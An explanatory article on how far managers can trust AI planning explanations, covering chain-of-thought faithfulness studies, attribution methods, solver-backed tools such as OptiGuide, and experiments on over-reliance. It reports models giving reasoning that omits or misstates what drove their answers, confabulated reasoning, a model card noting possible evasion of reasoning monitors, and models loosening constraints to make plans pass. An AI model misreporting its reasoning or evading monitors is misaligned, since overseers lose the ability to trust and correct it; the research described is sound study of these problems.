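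In Young's summary, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the more practical argument in 2025 that a model's reasoning can be informative even when it is not faithful. A model that has to compare 12 suppliers on price, delivery and minimum order will probably need to write down intermediate results, and a reader might notice that one of the delivery dates is wrong. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research that fits this view, in which written reasoning influenced the answer more when a problem needed heavier computation and when developers had tuned the model for reasoning. But answers often did not depend on the written reasoning at all, even where it was long and plausible. The manager therefore has good grounds to read the working for mistakes, but she can't conclude that the director's preference played no part just because the working doesn't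 mention it.

A model's written reasoning can also include events that never happened. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers planted the concept "antibiotic" in the internal state of a small reasoning model and asked it for a haiku about a quark. The model wrote about antibiotics, and its reasoning included a false account of the user first asking about a quark and then correcting themselves. The researchers caused this deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often models invent such events in ordinary use.

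### Measuring which parts of the prompt mattered

Researchers can also ignore the stated reasons and measure how each part of the input affects the output. SHAP, a widely used method, is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Suppose the model chooses B with probability 0.2 when the prompt contains neither the director's remark nor the delivery records, 0.6 with only the remark, 0.3 with only the records, and 0.9 with both. Adding the remark first raises the probability by 0.4, and adding it second raises it by 0.6, so the remark's Shapley value is the average, 0.5. Adding the records raises the probability by 0.1 if they come first and 0.3 if they come second, so their value is 0.2. The two values add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

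The manager would learn that the remark mattered more than the records, whatever the model wrote about reliability. A related method, CC-SHAP, compares the scores for the answer with those for the reasoning text. If the remark strongly affects the answer but hardly affects the reasons, the answer and the reasons probably have different sources.

Such scores have several limits. They can only explain a single number, which is easy to find in a choice between suppliers but hard to find in a two-page plan. A prompt with 20 parts has more than a million combinations, so software has to estimate the scores from a sample. Earlier work with Shapley values, mentioned in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026), found that models can also react strongly to words that look unimportant. A score of 0.5 doesn't show whether the model treated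 the director's preference as an instruction, a tiebreaker or evidence of quality.

Goethals and colleagues propose a method for finding what would have to be missing from the prompt for the output to change, which is closer to a question a manager would ask. Their algorithm needs a classifier (a program that checks each output for some property), a score that summarises many outputs, and a threshold. In the café example, the property could be "recommends supplier B", the score could be the share of ten runs that do so, and the threshold could be five out of ten.

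The algorithm first runs the full prompt ten times. If the model recommends B in nine of those runs, there is a consistent answer to explain. The algorithm then replaces one sentence at a time with underscores, runs each altered prompt ten times and counts how often the model still recommends B. Suppose hiding the director's remark cuts the count to three, while hiding any other sentence leaves it at seven or more. The remark is then an explanation by itself, because without it the model would usually not have recommended B.

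The algorithm next hides combinations of the remaining sentences, starting with the most promising pairs. Hiding both the delivery records and a line about penalties for late deliveries might lower the score to four, which gives a second explanation. Once a combination works, the algorithm discards every larger combination that contains it, so no explanation includes an unnecessary sentence. In the published experiments, it stopped after finding five explanations or after 60 seconds.

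Goethals and colleagues tried this on two small models, looking at political slant, toxic language and negative sentiment. In one case, a model continued a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Donald Trump ten times, and a classifier labelled eight of the stories right-leaning. Hiding the word "Trump" reduced this to zero, and hiding "to" reduced it to one. The second result may be true of the model, but a manager would struggle to justify a decision to her director with it.

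The words that the algorithm found had some effect on new headlines. Headlines that contained many of them produced right-leaning stories 49.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.3 per cent for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the first figure to 31.4 per cent. The results for sentiment were weaker. Paraphrasing the sentences that the algorithm had identified reduced the average negative score from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences reduced it to 0.31.

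Ten runs can also give a misleading result. If the model recommended B 60 per cent of the time no matter which sentence was missing, a sentence with no effect would still pass as an explanation about one time in six. More runs reduce this risk, and the experiments on toxicity used 100 for each prompt. The method is especially useful to businesses because it needs only a model's outputs, so it also works on models they rent.

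### Tracing the computation

Researchers who have access to a model's internal numbers can try to follow its computation. Anthropic did this in 2025 for Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. A reader would have had no reason to doubt this description, because the answer was right and the method described is a correct way to add.

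This is more direct evidence of a mismatch than a planted hint can provide, but it concerns one short sum. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried to detect unfaithful reasoning automatically. Their method translates a model's internal states into associated words, tracks how these change across layers and through the text, and trains a classifier to separate faithful reasoning from unfaithful. They report a balanced accuracy (the average of the detector's success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts) of 0.749 for one model and 0.737 for the other, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

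Suppose 20 of the manager's next 100 recommendations come with unfaithful reasoning, and a detector correctly classifies three-quarters of both the faithful and the unfaithful cases. It would catch 15 of the 20 unfaithful cases but also flag 20 of the 80 faithful ones, so 20 of its 35 warnings would be false.

The detector also depends on the labels it learned from. Four of the five test sets come from a benchmark with human annotations, so the detector may have learned the annotators' mistakes. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that another type of detector, which scores each chain of thought, fails when the model's answer is wrong. A manager would most want a warning in those cases.

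### How far developers can monitor the newest models

Developers also read agents' written reasoning, often with the help of other models, to catch misbehavior. The reasoning can be incomplete as long as it reveals enough for an observer to notice the problem. Researchers call this property monitorability.

The newest reports suggest that monitoring models' reasoning is getting harder. When OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Stack reported that the company's model card described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade them, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text.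 OpenAI suggests that the risk may mostly be confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which is roughly consistent with METR's argument. Overall, OpenAI's tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that can pass data through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. The report doesn't directly concern purchasing, but a café chain that switches to a newer model for better recommendations shouldn't assume that the reasoning it can read will also improve.

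### Explaining one output

Most of these methods describe what a model tends to do, but the manager wants to know why it recommended B on Tuesday. Goethals and colleagues illustrate the difference by asking GPT-2, an old and small model, 100 times for a horrible short story about a dog. Most of the stories had a negative tone, but some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average tone was positive, though a good number of stories were still negative. The word therefore explains the shift in the average but not the tone of every story.

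Suppose the model recommends B in 90 of 100 runs with the director's remark and in 30 of 100 without it. At most 30 of the 90 recommendations would have happened anyway, so at least 60 depended on the remark. These numbers don't show whether Tuesday's recommendation was one of the 60, just as higher cancer rates among smokers don't tell a doctor whether smoking caused a particular patient's lung cancer.

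The manager may not know the whole prompt. Most tools send the model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or the company. If it tells the model to favour suppliers with a long-term contract, and B has one, she could delete every sentence she wrote and still get B. Standing instructions can also change what the reasoning discloses. Gema and colleagues added an instruction that asked models to attribute relevant information to its source. This narrowed the gap between user messages and tool results in seven of the 15 models, but in some cases only because disclosure got worse for user messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 percentage points.

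The supplier may also have updated the model since Tuesday. Researchers face this problem too. Young lists a possible update to the hosted DeepSeek-R1 as one reason its score differed so much from Anthropic's. Keeping the original request, settings and model version would remove part of this uncertainty.

### From quiz questions to purchase orders

None of these studies tested a model on ordering stock, planning a route or writing a roster. Most used questions with one correct answer, and the others used news stories, opinions or short pieces of fiction. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that each planted-hint test is tied to a particular task or shortcut, so researchers must design a new one for every setting. The finding that a model can use something in its input without mentioning it seems the safest to apply to operational planning. Specific rates, such as 25 or 69.7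 per cent, are a poor guide to how a model would behave in purchasing.

Models may disclose what influenced them less often in planning than in the quizzes. Much of an agent's information comes from tools and documents, where Gema and colleagues found the least disclosure. Models may also mention helpful influences less often than harmful ones. *Lie to Me*, by Young, describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. Last week's plan is usually a helpful hint, so a model may well not mention its influence. However, a plan with many quantities and limits may force a model to write out more of its working, which would make the stated reasoning more informative.

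Faithfulness is also a poor guide to whether the plan is good. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much each step of a model's reasoning depended on earlier steps that it didn't appear to need from the text. On mathematical and other multi-step problems, this hidden dependence was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but only weakly or inconsistently with wrong answers. The manager still has to check B's price, capacity and delivery dates, and a solver can compare B with the alternatives without an explanation of what the language model did.

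A company could run a planted-hint test on its own work fairly cheaply. The café chain could take 100 past purchasing requests and submit each one several times with the director's remark and several times without it. If B's share of the recommendations hardly changed, the manager could tell the director that his preference has little effect on what the tool recommends. If it rose sharply, she could remove the remark from the prompt, whether or not the model had ever mentioned it.

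## Prototypes in which a solver computes the plan and a language model explains it

When a solver computes a plan, the reasons for it are in the objective and constraints, so it matters much less whether a language model's stated reasons are faithful. Prototypes can show that a language model can turn a manager's question into a calculation and put the result into words, and tests can measure how often it makes mistakes. Neither can show whether managers make better decisions with its help.

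### Comparing a plan with the user's alternative

Researchers were working on explanations of computed plans before language models could hold a useful conversation. In AI planning, software searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, listed six questions that users might ask about the result, including why the plan contains one action and not another, why something is impossible, and why a change in circumstances does or doesn't require a new plan.

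Someone who asks "why did you do that?" often has another action in mind. Fox and colleagues therefore thought that a good answer should show that the user's alternative either makes the goal unreachable or leads to a plan that is no better. Retelling the steps of the search or saying "because it got me closer to the goal" would not help. The answer also depends on what the user wants to compare, because one plan may be slower but cheaper than another. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) calls the alternative a foil and adds that users should be able to verify the comparison themselves.

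Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, built a system in which the user picks an action in the plan and chooses a replacement from a list of actions possible at that point. The software then computes a new plan containing the replacement, and the user compares the two plans.

In their example, two trucks deliver two packages to different places, which takes 62 units of time. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve, so she asks the software to load package 1 onto truck 1, which already holds package 2. If the software replans from the beginning, it swaps the packages, so package 1 is on truck 1 as she asked, but both trucks still leave. If it replans from the moment after her change, truck 1 delivers both packages and the plan takes 104 units. She then knows that keeping a truck in reserve would add 42 units of time.

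Replanning from that moment can also make the user's idea look much worse than it is. Borgo and colleagues describe a variant in which one driver starts far from the trucks. The new plan needs only one driver, but it keeps the earlier part of the old plan, so everyone waits while the distant driver walks over. It takes 186 units, whereas a plan without the walk would take 104. Planning the parts before and after her change separately removes the walk but can lose other context she had in mind, a problem Borgo and colleagues left for future work.

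*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) proposed a wrapper that turns a question such as "why A rather than B?" into a hypothetical problem for an organisation's existing planning software. The organisation could add explanations without replacing the software. Language models later let users ask such questions in their own words.

### How OptiGuide answers a question

Microsoft uses a solver to decide which servers to send to which data centres. Its planners know the business but often don't know the mathematics, so they used to take their questions to engineers. Answering one what-if question could require more than three operators and an on-call engineer. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes OptiGuide, which was designed to answer such questions directly.

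The planner types a question, and OptiGuide adds examples of earlier questions with the code that answers them. The language model then writes code for the new question. For "What if we prohibit shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2?", it only needs one line that sets the quantity on that route to zero. A component called the safeguard checks the code and can send it back for correction. The solver computes a new plan, and the language model uses the output to compare the new plan with the old one in its answer. Other questions, such as how much stock a supplier held last month, only need a database search.

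The solver computes the plan, so the language model cannot relax a capacity limit to give a more pleasing answer. This arrangement also keeps the company's databases on its own systems, although the language model still receives the results so that it can word the answer.

### An example with two suppliers

Suppose a ski resort needs at least 120 bags of road salt for January. Supplier A charges $4 a bag and can provide up to 60, while supplier B charges $6 and can provide up to 100. If a and b are the numbers of bags from each supplier, the solver minimises 4a + 6b, subject to a + b ≥ 120, a ≤ 60 and b ≤ 100, with neither quantity below zero. The best plan is to buy 60 bags from each supplier, which costs $600.

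The resort's buyer first asks why she needs supplier B, which charges more. She needs B because A can provide only half the salt. She can also check that no other plan is cheaper. The cost 4a + 6b equals 6(a + b) − 2a. The first term is at least 6 × 120 = $720, because she needs 120 bags, and the second subtracts at most 2 × 60 = $120, because A has only 60, so every plan costs at least $600.

Fox and colleagues remarked that results from linear programming, the mathematics used here, are hard to explain without "appealing to authority". The buyer's case is an exception because the whole proof fits in a few lines. A plan with thousands of constraints rarely has such a short proof, so its users will usually have to trust that the solver has found the best plan, even if they can check individual alternatives.

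She then asks what more capacity at supplier A would be worth. With one more bag from A and one fewer from B, the cost would be 4 × 61 + 6 × 59 = $598. The $2 saving is the shadow price of A's capacity, meaning the improvement in the best result when a limit loosens by one unit. She could therefore pay A up to $2 extra for each additional bag and be no worse off. This value holds only for the next 60 bags, because after that A would be supplying the whole order. Extra capacity at B is worth nothing, since B already has 40 bags to spare.

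Shadow prices are less dependable when a plan contains yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a warehouse, because a small change in a limit can make no difference to the result or cause a sudden jump in it. Microsoft's server plan contains many such decisions. OptiGuide handles what-if questions by changing the number and running the solver again, which works with or without yes-or-no decisions.

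If demand rises by 10 per cent, the resort needs 132 bags. Supplier A has none left, so the extra 12 come from B and cost $72.

Finally, the buyer asks whether she can avoid supplier B altogether. She can't, because she needs 120 bags and A can supply only 60. The solver reports that the problem is infeasible, meaning that no plan satisfies every constraint. That alone explains little, but many solvers can also find an irreducible infeasible subsystem. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) defines this as a set of constraints that can't all hold together, but can if any one is removed. Here, the set consists of the need for 120 bags, A's limit of 60 and the ban on B. It doesn't include B's limit of 100, because removing that limit wouldn't make the problem feasible. The buyer can therefore settle for 60 bags, get another 60 from A, or lift the ban.

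### When the system answers a different question

Now suppose the buyer asks about a 10 per cent rise in demand and the language model writes code that adds 10 bags instead of 12. The solver finds the best plan for 130 bags, which costs $660. The system replies: "A 10 per cent rise in demand would cost an extra $60. Supplier A is already at full capacity, so supplier B would provide the additional bags." The cost and the reason are correct for 130 bags, but the buyer needed the answer for 132.

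The safeguard would probably not catch this, because the code is valid but does the wrong thing. Li and colleagues saw the same type of failure in OptiGuide, where generated code ran smoothly but was wrong, for example because it matched the wrong text. Some questions also have several reasonable readings. In an example from Li and colleagues, a planner asks to receive a shipment "fifteen days earlier", which could mean earlier than today, than the current plan or than the deadline.

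The buyer could catch the mistake if she saw the change to the model, "demand: 120 → 130", next to the answer. OptiGuide can display its intermediate steps, but users can switch them off. It would be safer to always show the old and new numbers and to take them directly from the code, because the language model may write "demand increased by 10 per cent" again if it describes its own edit.

In *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025) criticise OptiGuide for handling only simple what-if questions and for summarising results without exploring the reasons for them. A question about closing a warehouse, for instance, may require a system to delete the warehouse's capacity constraint and adjust the rest of the network. Their own system explains both the changes to the code and the resulting plan.

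The system also measures how much a question changes the model. It represents the original and edited models as graphs, with a point for each decision and constraint and lines between those that are connected. It counts the differences between the graphs and divides by the size of the larger one. The salt model's graph has ten numbers: two limits for the demand constraint, two limits and a price for each supplier, and two connecting lines. Raising demand to 132 changes one of the ten, so the score is 0.1.

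Zhang and colleagues suggest that a higher score signals a larger impact on the decision, but the salt example shows that this can be unreliable. Barring supplier B also changes one number, from 100 to 0, and scores 0.1, even though it leaves the buyer with no plan. The mistaken change to 130 bags scores 0.1 too. The score measures the size of the edit, which may help an engineer review it, but the buyer still needs to know how the edit affects her costs and whether it matches her question.

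### How often the answers are right

Li and colleagues tested OptiGuide on five planning problems, including assigning workers and choosing sites for facilities. They generated sets of closely related questions, usually 10 to 30 in each, and had a language model rephrase some of them. OptiGuide passed a set only if it answered every question in it correctly. With GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, and ten examples in the prompt, it passed an average of 93 per cent of the sets.

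The examples in that test came from the same set as the question. If the buyer asked about a ban on supplier B, the prompt might already show how to ban supplier A. When the examples came from other sets, the best result was 84 per cent, and without any examples it was 59 per cent. Newer models probably do better in all three cases. The difference still matters to planners, because an unusual disruption is likely to prompt a question that the examples don't cover.

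*Democratizing Optimization with Generative AI* (Simchi-Levi, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft piloted the system from March to October 2023 and deployed it broadly that November. The system gives planners a list of supported questions and shows a standard message when a question falls outside it. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of around 90 per cent with GPT-4. Neither publication reports how many wrong answers were obviously wrong. This would be useful to know because a planner can ask again after an error message but may act on a wrong cost that looks plausible.

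The two publications also describe the main benefit differently. The chapter on supply chain decisions estimates that the system saved planners around 23 per cent of the time they spent investigating the plan. *Democratizing Optimization with Generative AI* reports a 23 per cent reduction in the time spent by the whole fulfilment team. If investigations took up 30 per cent of the team's week, the chapter's estimate would amount to about 7 per cent of the week, less than a third of the saving reported in the other paper.

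*Democratizing Optimization with Generative AI* also reports that the average wait for an answer fell from 2.5 days to almost nothing. Some reduction is plausible, because planners no longer have to wait for an engineer. But people who worked on the system supplied all these figures, and faster answers are an improvement only if they are right about as often as the engineer's were.

### What the explanation takes for granted

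As with the patio heaters, a sound explanation can rest on wrong data. If supplier A raised its price to $7 last week and nobody updated the system, the language model would still explain that A is cheaper. The recommended plan would actually cost $780, while buying 20 bags from A and 100 from B would cost $740. The objective may also be incomplete. If A's bags often arrive wet, a solver that counts only the price won't account for that.

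*Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization*, a case study by Venkatachalam (2025), shows how much can depend on such inputs. The system helps a retailer move stock among distribution centres before they run out. A solver decides the transfers, and language models write summaries for different roles, so that an analyst can see individual products and an executive can see regions. Venkatachalam simulated five centres and created shortages at one of them. The system moved 294 units and reported savings of $394,734.

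That is about $1,340 per unit moved. The savings come from replacing the simulated penalty for running out of stock with the ordinary cost of holding stock, so they depend heavily on the penalty someone entered. A planner defending the transfers to her director would have to explain why a missing unit should cost that much. The language model can report the penalty, but it can't determine how much disappointing a customer costs the company.

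The summary instructions also require the language model to report cost savings only when the simulated cost is higher without transfers than with them. A reader would therefore see the weeks when transfers saved money but might not see a week when they cost more, so the summary could be too favourable even if each number were accurate.

Some of the published numbers are also hard to reconcile. The projected shortage at the affected centre reaches 1,141 units by week 38, yet according to the case study, transfers of only 294 units restored its stock to a positive level. The figures may cover different products or weeks, but a planner would have to ask whether they do. Venkatachalam reports no test of whether the generated explanations were accurate, so the study shows that the parts work together in a simulation but not whether the summaries are reliable.

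### Repairing a plan that can't work

An infeasible result can mean that the optimisation model contains a mistake or that the user has asked for something impossible. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a tool that writes optimisation models from conversation and treats every infeasible result as a mistake in the model. When the solver finds no plan, the tool sends the error back to the language model, which revises the optimisation model and tries again. This works well if, for example, the language model entered a capacity of 6 bags instead of 60.

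Letting the language model repair the problem is risky when the problem really has no solution. If the buyer bars supplier B, the language model could reduce demand to 60 bags to make the problem solvable. The solver would then return a plan for $240, and the resort would run out of salt in mid-January. *ORPilot* suggests adding a program that separates modelling mistakes from impossible requests, followed by a plain-language account of the conflicting constraints.

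*ORPilot* also claims that no language-model tool for operations research yet offers such diagnosis. This claim seems too strong, because *OptiChat* (2025), which presents a system that helps practitioners work with optimisation models, cites a 2024 article by Chen, Constante-Flores and Li on diagnosing infeasible problems with language models.

*OptiRepair* (2026) measured how well language models use the solver's diagnosis. It gave them broken supply-chain models along with the conflicting constraints and allowed up to 20 rounds of correction. On average, 22 general-purpose language models repaired 27.6 per cent of the problems. Much smaller models trained for the task, with the solver checking their repairs during training, repaired 97.2 per cent. The trained models had practised on this kind of problem, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do on others. But it does suggest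 that the most capable chatbot may not be the best at repairing a company's plans.

A repair that the solver accepts may still be unworkable in practice. About one in four of the general models' feasible repairs violated supply-chain theory. In the salt example, a language model could raise A's capacity from 60 to 120 bags, and the solver would accept the change, although A still has only 60. Better prompts did not reliably help. With one changed prompt, one model's result rose by 7.4 percentage points, while another's fell by 24.1. *OptiRepair* found that writing operational rules as checks the solver could run helped more than using a larger model. For the salt order, such a check could allow only the supplier to change its own capacity.

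### When a language model writes the whole model

OptiGuide makes small changes to an optimization model that specialists have already built. A company without such specialists might instead describe its problem in words and let a language model write the whole optimization model. The result is much harder to check because there is no trusted original to compare it with.

Researchers measure this ability with collections of problems whose answers they know. In one problem from the NL4OPT collection, a factory can make up to 20 colour printers and 30 black-and-white printers a day. The same machine installs the paper trays in both kinds and can handle only 35 printers a day. The factory earns $200 on each colour printer and $70 on each black-and-white one. The most profitable plan is to make 20 colour and 15 black-and-white printers, for a daily profit of $5,050.

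If the language model left out the tray machine's limit, the solver would recommend 20 and 30 printers and report a profit of $6,100. It would label this plan optimal, which it is for the model it received. The plan would look better than the correct one until the factory tried to install 50 paper trays and could not. When a manager compares two generated models, a surprisingly good result can therefore mean that a constraint is missing.

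An undergraduate dissertation by Zhang (2025), *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on several of these collections. The model solved 78.8 per cent of the NL4OPT problems, and 92.3 per cent when it reviewed and rewrote its own work. On IndustryOR, a collection of 100 problems from real industries, its score rose from 37 to 50 per cent. Because this is a student project and other models have since overtaken DeepSeek-R1, the exact scores matter less than the gap between the two collections. That gap may understate the difficulty of real work, because a test problem has to state every fact that the answer requires, while people at a real factory may not think to mention something they all know, such as the tray machine.

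More than 65 per cent of the errors Zhang classified involved problems such as invented or misused software commands. A missing constraint is harder to notice than these errors because the program still runs, whereas a faulty command usually stops it.

In the chapter on Microsoft's system, Simchi-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the tools to validate a complete model written by a language model. In their experience, the technology could handle simple supply chains but was unreliable on complex industrial ones. Companies therefore usually start with models written by specialists. *Democratizing Optimization with Generative AI* proposes a verifier that would either certify a generated model or produce a counterexample, a plan that the model allows but the user's description rules out. For the faulty printer model, the plan to make 50 printers would be a counterexample. According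 to the paper, the general problem is computationally hard, but fast methods may be possible for common types of model.

Such a verifier would also need information about what the user meant. If she never mentioned the tray machine, no program could tell from her description that its limit was missing. But she might recognise at once that a plan to make 50 printers a day is impossible, so it is useful to show her plans even if she can't read the equations.

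*TACIT* (2026) builds on this ability by repairing models from plans that users have accepted or rejected. Suppose the salt buyer rejects the plan to buy 60 bags from each supplier but accepts plans with 40 from A and 80 from B, or 30 and 90. Optimisation can find conditions that separate the accepted plans from the rejected one, and a language model can interpret them as business rules. The rule might be that B requires a minimum order of 80 bags, or that at least two-thirds of the salt must come from B. Both fit her answers, but for 150 bags they give different plans, costing $780 and $800. *TACIT* reports that a little feedback can be enough to repair complex mistakes and that the repaired models also work on new cases. The buyer should still see the rule in words before the company uses it, since she may know that B has no minimum order.

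### The 4I proposal

Simchi-Levi, Dai, Menache and Wu use Microsoft's experience to argue for a broader design. They think managers have made little use of optimisation because it is hard to keep informed, interpret, interact with and adapt. Their proposal sets out four principles, each with a minimum capability and some ways to measure it:

| Principle | What the system should do | Examples of measures |
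|---|---|---|
| Insight | Summarise the current situation before it computes a plan | Age and completeness of the data |
| Interpretability | Explain plans in plain language, based on the structure of the model | Share of decisions with an explanation; agreement with the solver's results |
| Interactivity | Answer what-if questions and compare plans side by side | Time to the first result; scenarios per hour |
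| Improvisation | Change the model safely and compute a new plan when conditions change | Time from a change to a new plan; share of edits validated without an expert |

At the ski resort, the system might begin by telling the buyer that supplier A's price is a week old. It would explain the split between the suppliers, let her try a larger order, and compute a new plan the same morning if A's lorry broke down. Interpretability also requires the system to capture what the buyer wants, as well as explain what it recommends.

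Several of the measures would reward a system for giving many quick answers, even wrong ones. A company could attach an explanation to every decision even if the explanations were poor. Checking the explanations against the solver's results is better, and would catch a summary that reported $70 when the solver had found $60. But it would not catch the misread question about demand, because the $60 in that answer matched the solver's result. To find that error, someone has to compare the buyer's words with the change to the model.

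Mistakes matter most under improvisation, because a mistranslated edit stays in the model and affects every later plan, while a mistranslated what-if question gives only one wrong answer. The proposal calls for a log of changes and for tests before a new model goes into use. One of its metrics is the share of edits that the system can validate without an expert, which a company could raise simply by making the validation less strict.

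## Controlled experiments: how planners and managers respond to recommendations and explanations

A dispatcher at a parcel firm asks a language model how many vans she needs on Friday. It recommends nine, explaining that she expects about 900 parcels and that each van holds 75. She needs 12, so if she accepts the recommendation, 225 parcels will stay in the warehouse. The explanation helps her if it leads her to notice the mistake, but does harm if it makes nine vans sound reasonable.

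Experiments can measure how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, because the researchers decide when the advice is wrong. Researchers have to report both rates, because someone who rejects every recommendation would never over-rely on the system but would gain nothing from it.

### Explanations and sources in a language model's answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. With each question, participants saw a prepared answer from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, though nobody told the participants this. Some answers came with a paragraph of reasons, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The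 table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

| What came with Theta's answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation made people more likely to follow Theta, whether it was right or wrong. It also made them less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3 per cent of participants wanted to ask one if they had seen no explanation, compared with 27.6 per cent if they had seen one. Asking a follow-up question might have helped the dispatcher discover her mistake.

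Providing sources without an explanation led participants to follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often, even though 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who didn't. Careful people probably check more, which may explain some of that gap. The links were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might only make a wrong answer look more credible.

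The best display depends on how often the tool is right. Theta was right half the time, and participants did best with sources alone, answering 52.6 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 51.5 per cent with both sources and an explanation. If Theta had been right nine times out of ten and people had behaved the same way, they would have scored 74.2 per cent with both and 69.2 per cent with sources alone. A company that doesn't know how often its planning tool is wrong can't tell from this experiment what the tool should display.

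Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Participants followed wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent of the time when it didn't. The dispatcher's explanation has the same kind of flaw, because nine vans hold only 675 parcels. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions. However, the contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, so the questions may account for some of the difference.

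Kim and colleagues also chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, and asked participants in the study not to search the internet. A dispatcher with ten years' experience would have more reason to doubt a figure of nine vans than most people have to doubt a claim about South America.

### Newer tests with language models

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that people accepted more wrong answers when they saw a model's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. Each condition had 25 participants, who judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. They seem to have found the model's chain of thought persuasive, although a careful reader can find mistakes in one.

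The study measures "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which depends on the tool as well as the person. Suppose a manager accepts eight out of ten plans but cannot tell good ones from bad. Her false trust would be 50 per cent with a tool that is wrong half the time but 10 per cent with one that is wrong one time in ten, although her judgement is equally poor in both cases.

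Other experiments use tasks closer to planning. *Is That Clear?* (2026) gives each participant three answers from a language model, two of which break one of the task's constraints. In planning, a roster with an unlicensed forklift driver would be such an answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) plants plausible errors in a model's responses and measures how much of the false information reaches the user's final submission. This measure suits planning better than a yes-or-no question because managers often edit draft plans, and mistakes can survive the editing.

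### People can prefer the less useful explanation

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), 102 people judged whether the food in a photograph contained more than a certain percentage of fat. Participants were right 46 per cent of the time unaided, 68 per cent with recommendations from a simulated AI, and 74 per cent with both recommendations and explanations. Explanations therefore improved decisions overall, although the two comparison groups had only 18 and 19 people.

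One type of explanation showed four photographs of meals that the system classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. When the recommendation was wrong, participants were right 63 per cent of the time with the photographs and 48 per cent with the list. Yet 63 per cent of participants preferred the system that gave the list, and 65 per cent trusted it more.

In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the system's decision instead of making their own. This time, 62 per cent preferred the photographs. A software supplier that asked users to predict its tool's output, or to say which explanation they liked, could therefore be misled about which one helps them reject bad advice.

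### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people read an explanation only to confirm a recommendation they have already accepted, making them think first might help. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals.

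In the ordinary designs, participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately. In the others, they had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it. These are called cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think when they decide.

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64 per cent of the time in the ordinary designs and 48 per cent of the time in the forcing designs. This difference of 0.36 standard deviations is usually considered small to moderate. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 per cent in the ordinary designs to 27 per cent in the forcing designs. But even with the forcing designs, participants did worse than people who had no AI, who found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time on the same questions.

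Across all the questions, people answered 56 per cent correctly with the ordinary designs and 57 per cent with the forcing designs. A quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, and the improvement on those alone should have raised the overall score by nearly five percentage points. The averages therefore suggest that people did worse with the forcing designs when the advice was right, scoring roughly 67 per cent instead of 72. Making people think seems to have led them to reject some good advice as well as bad advice.

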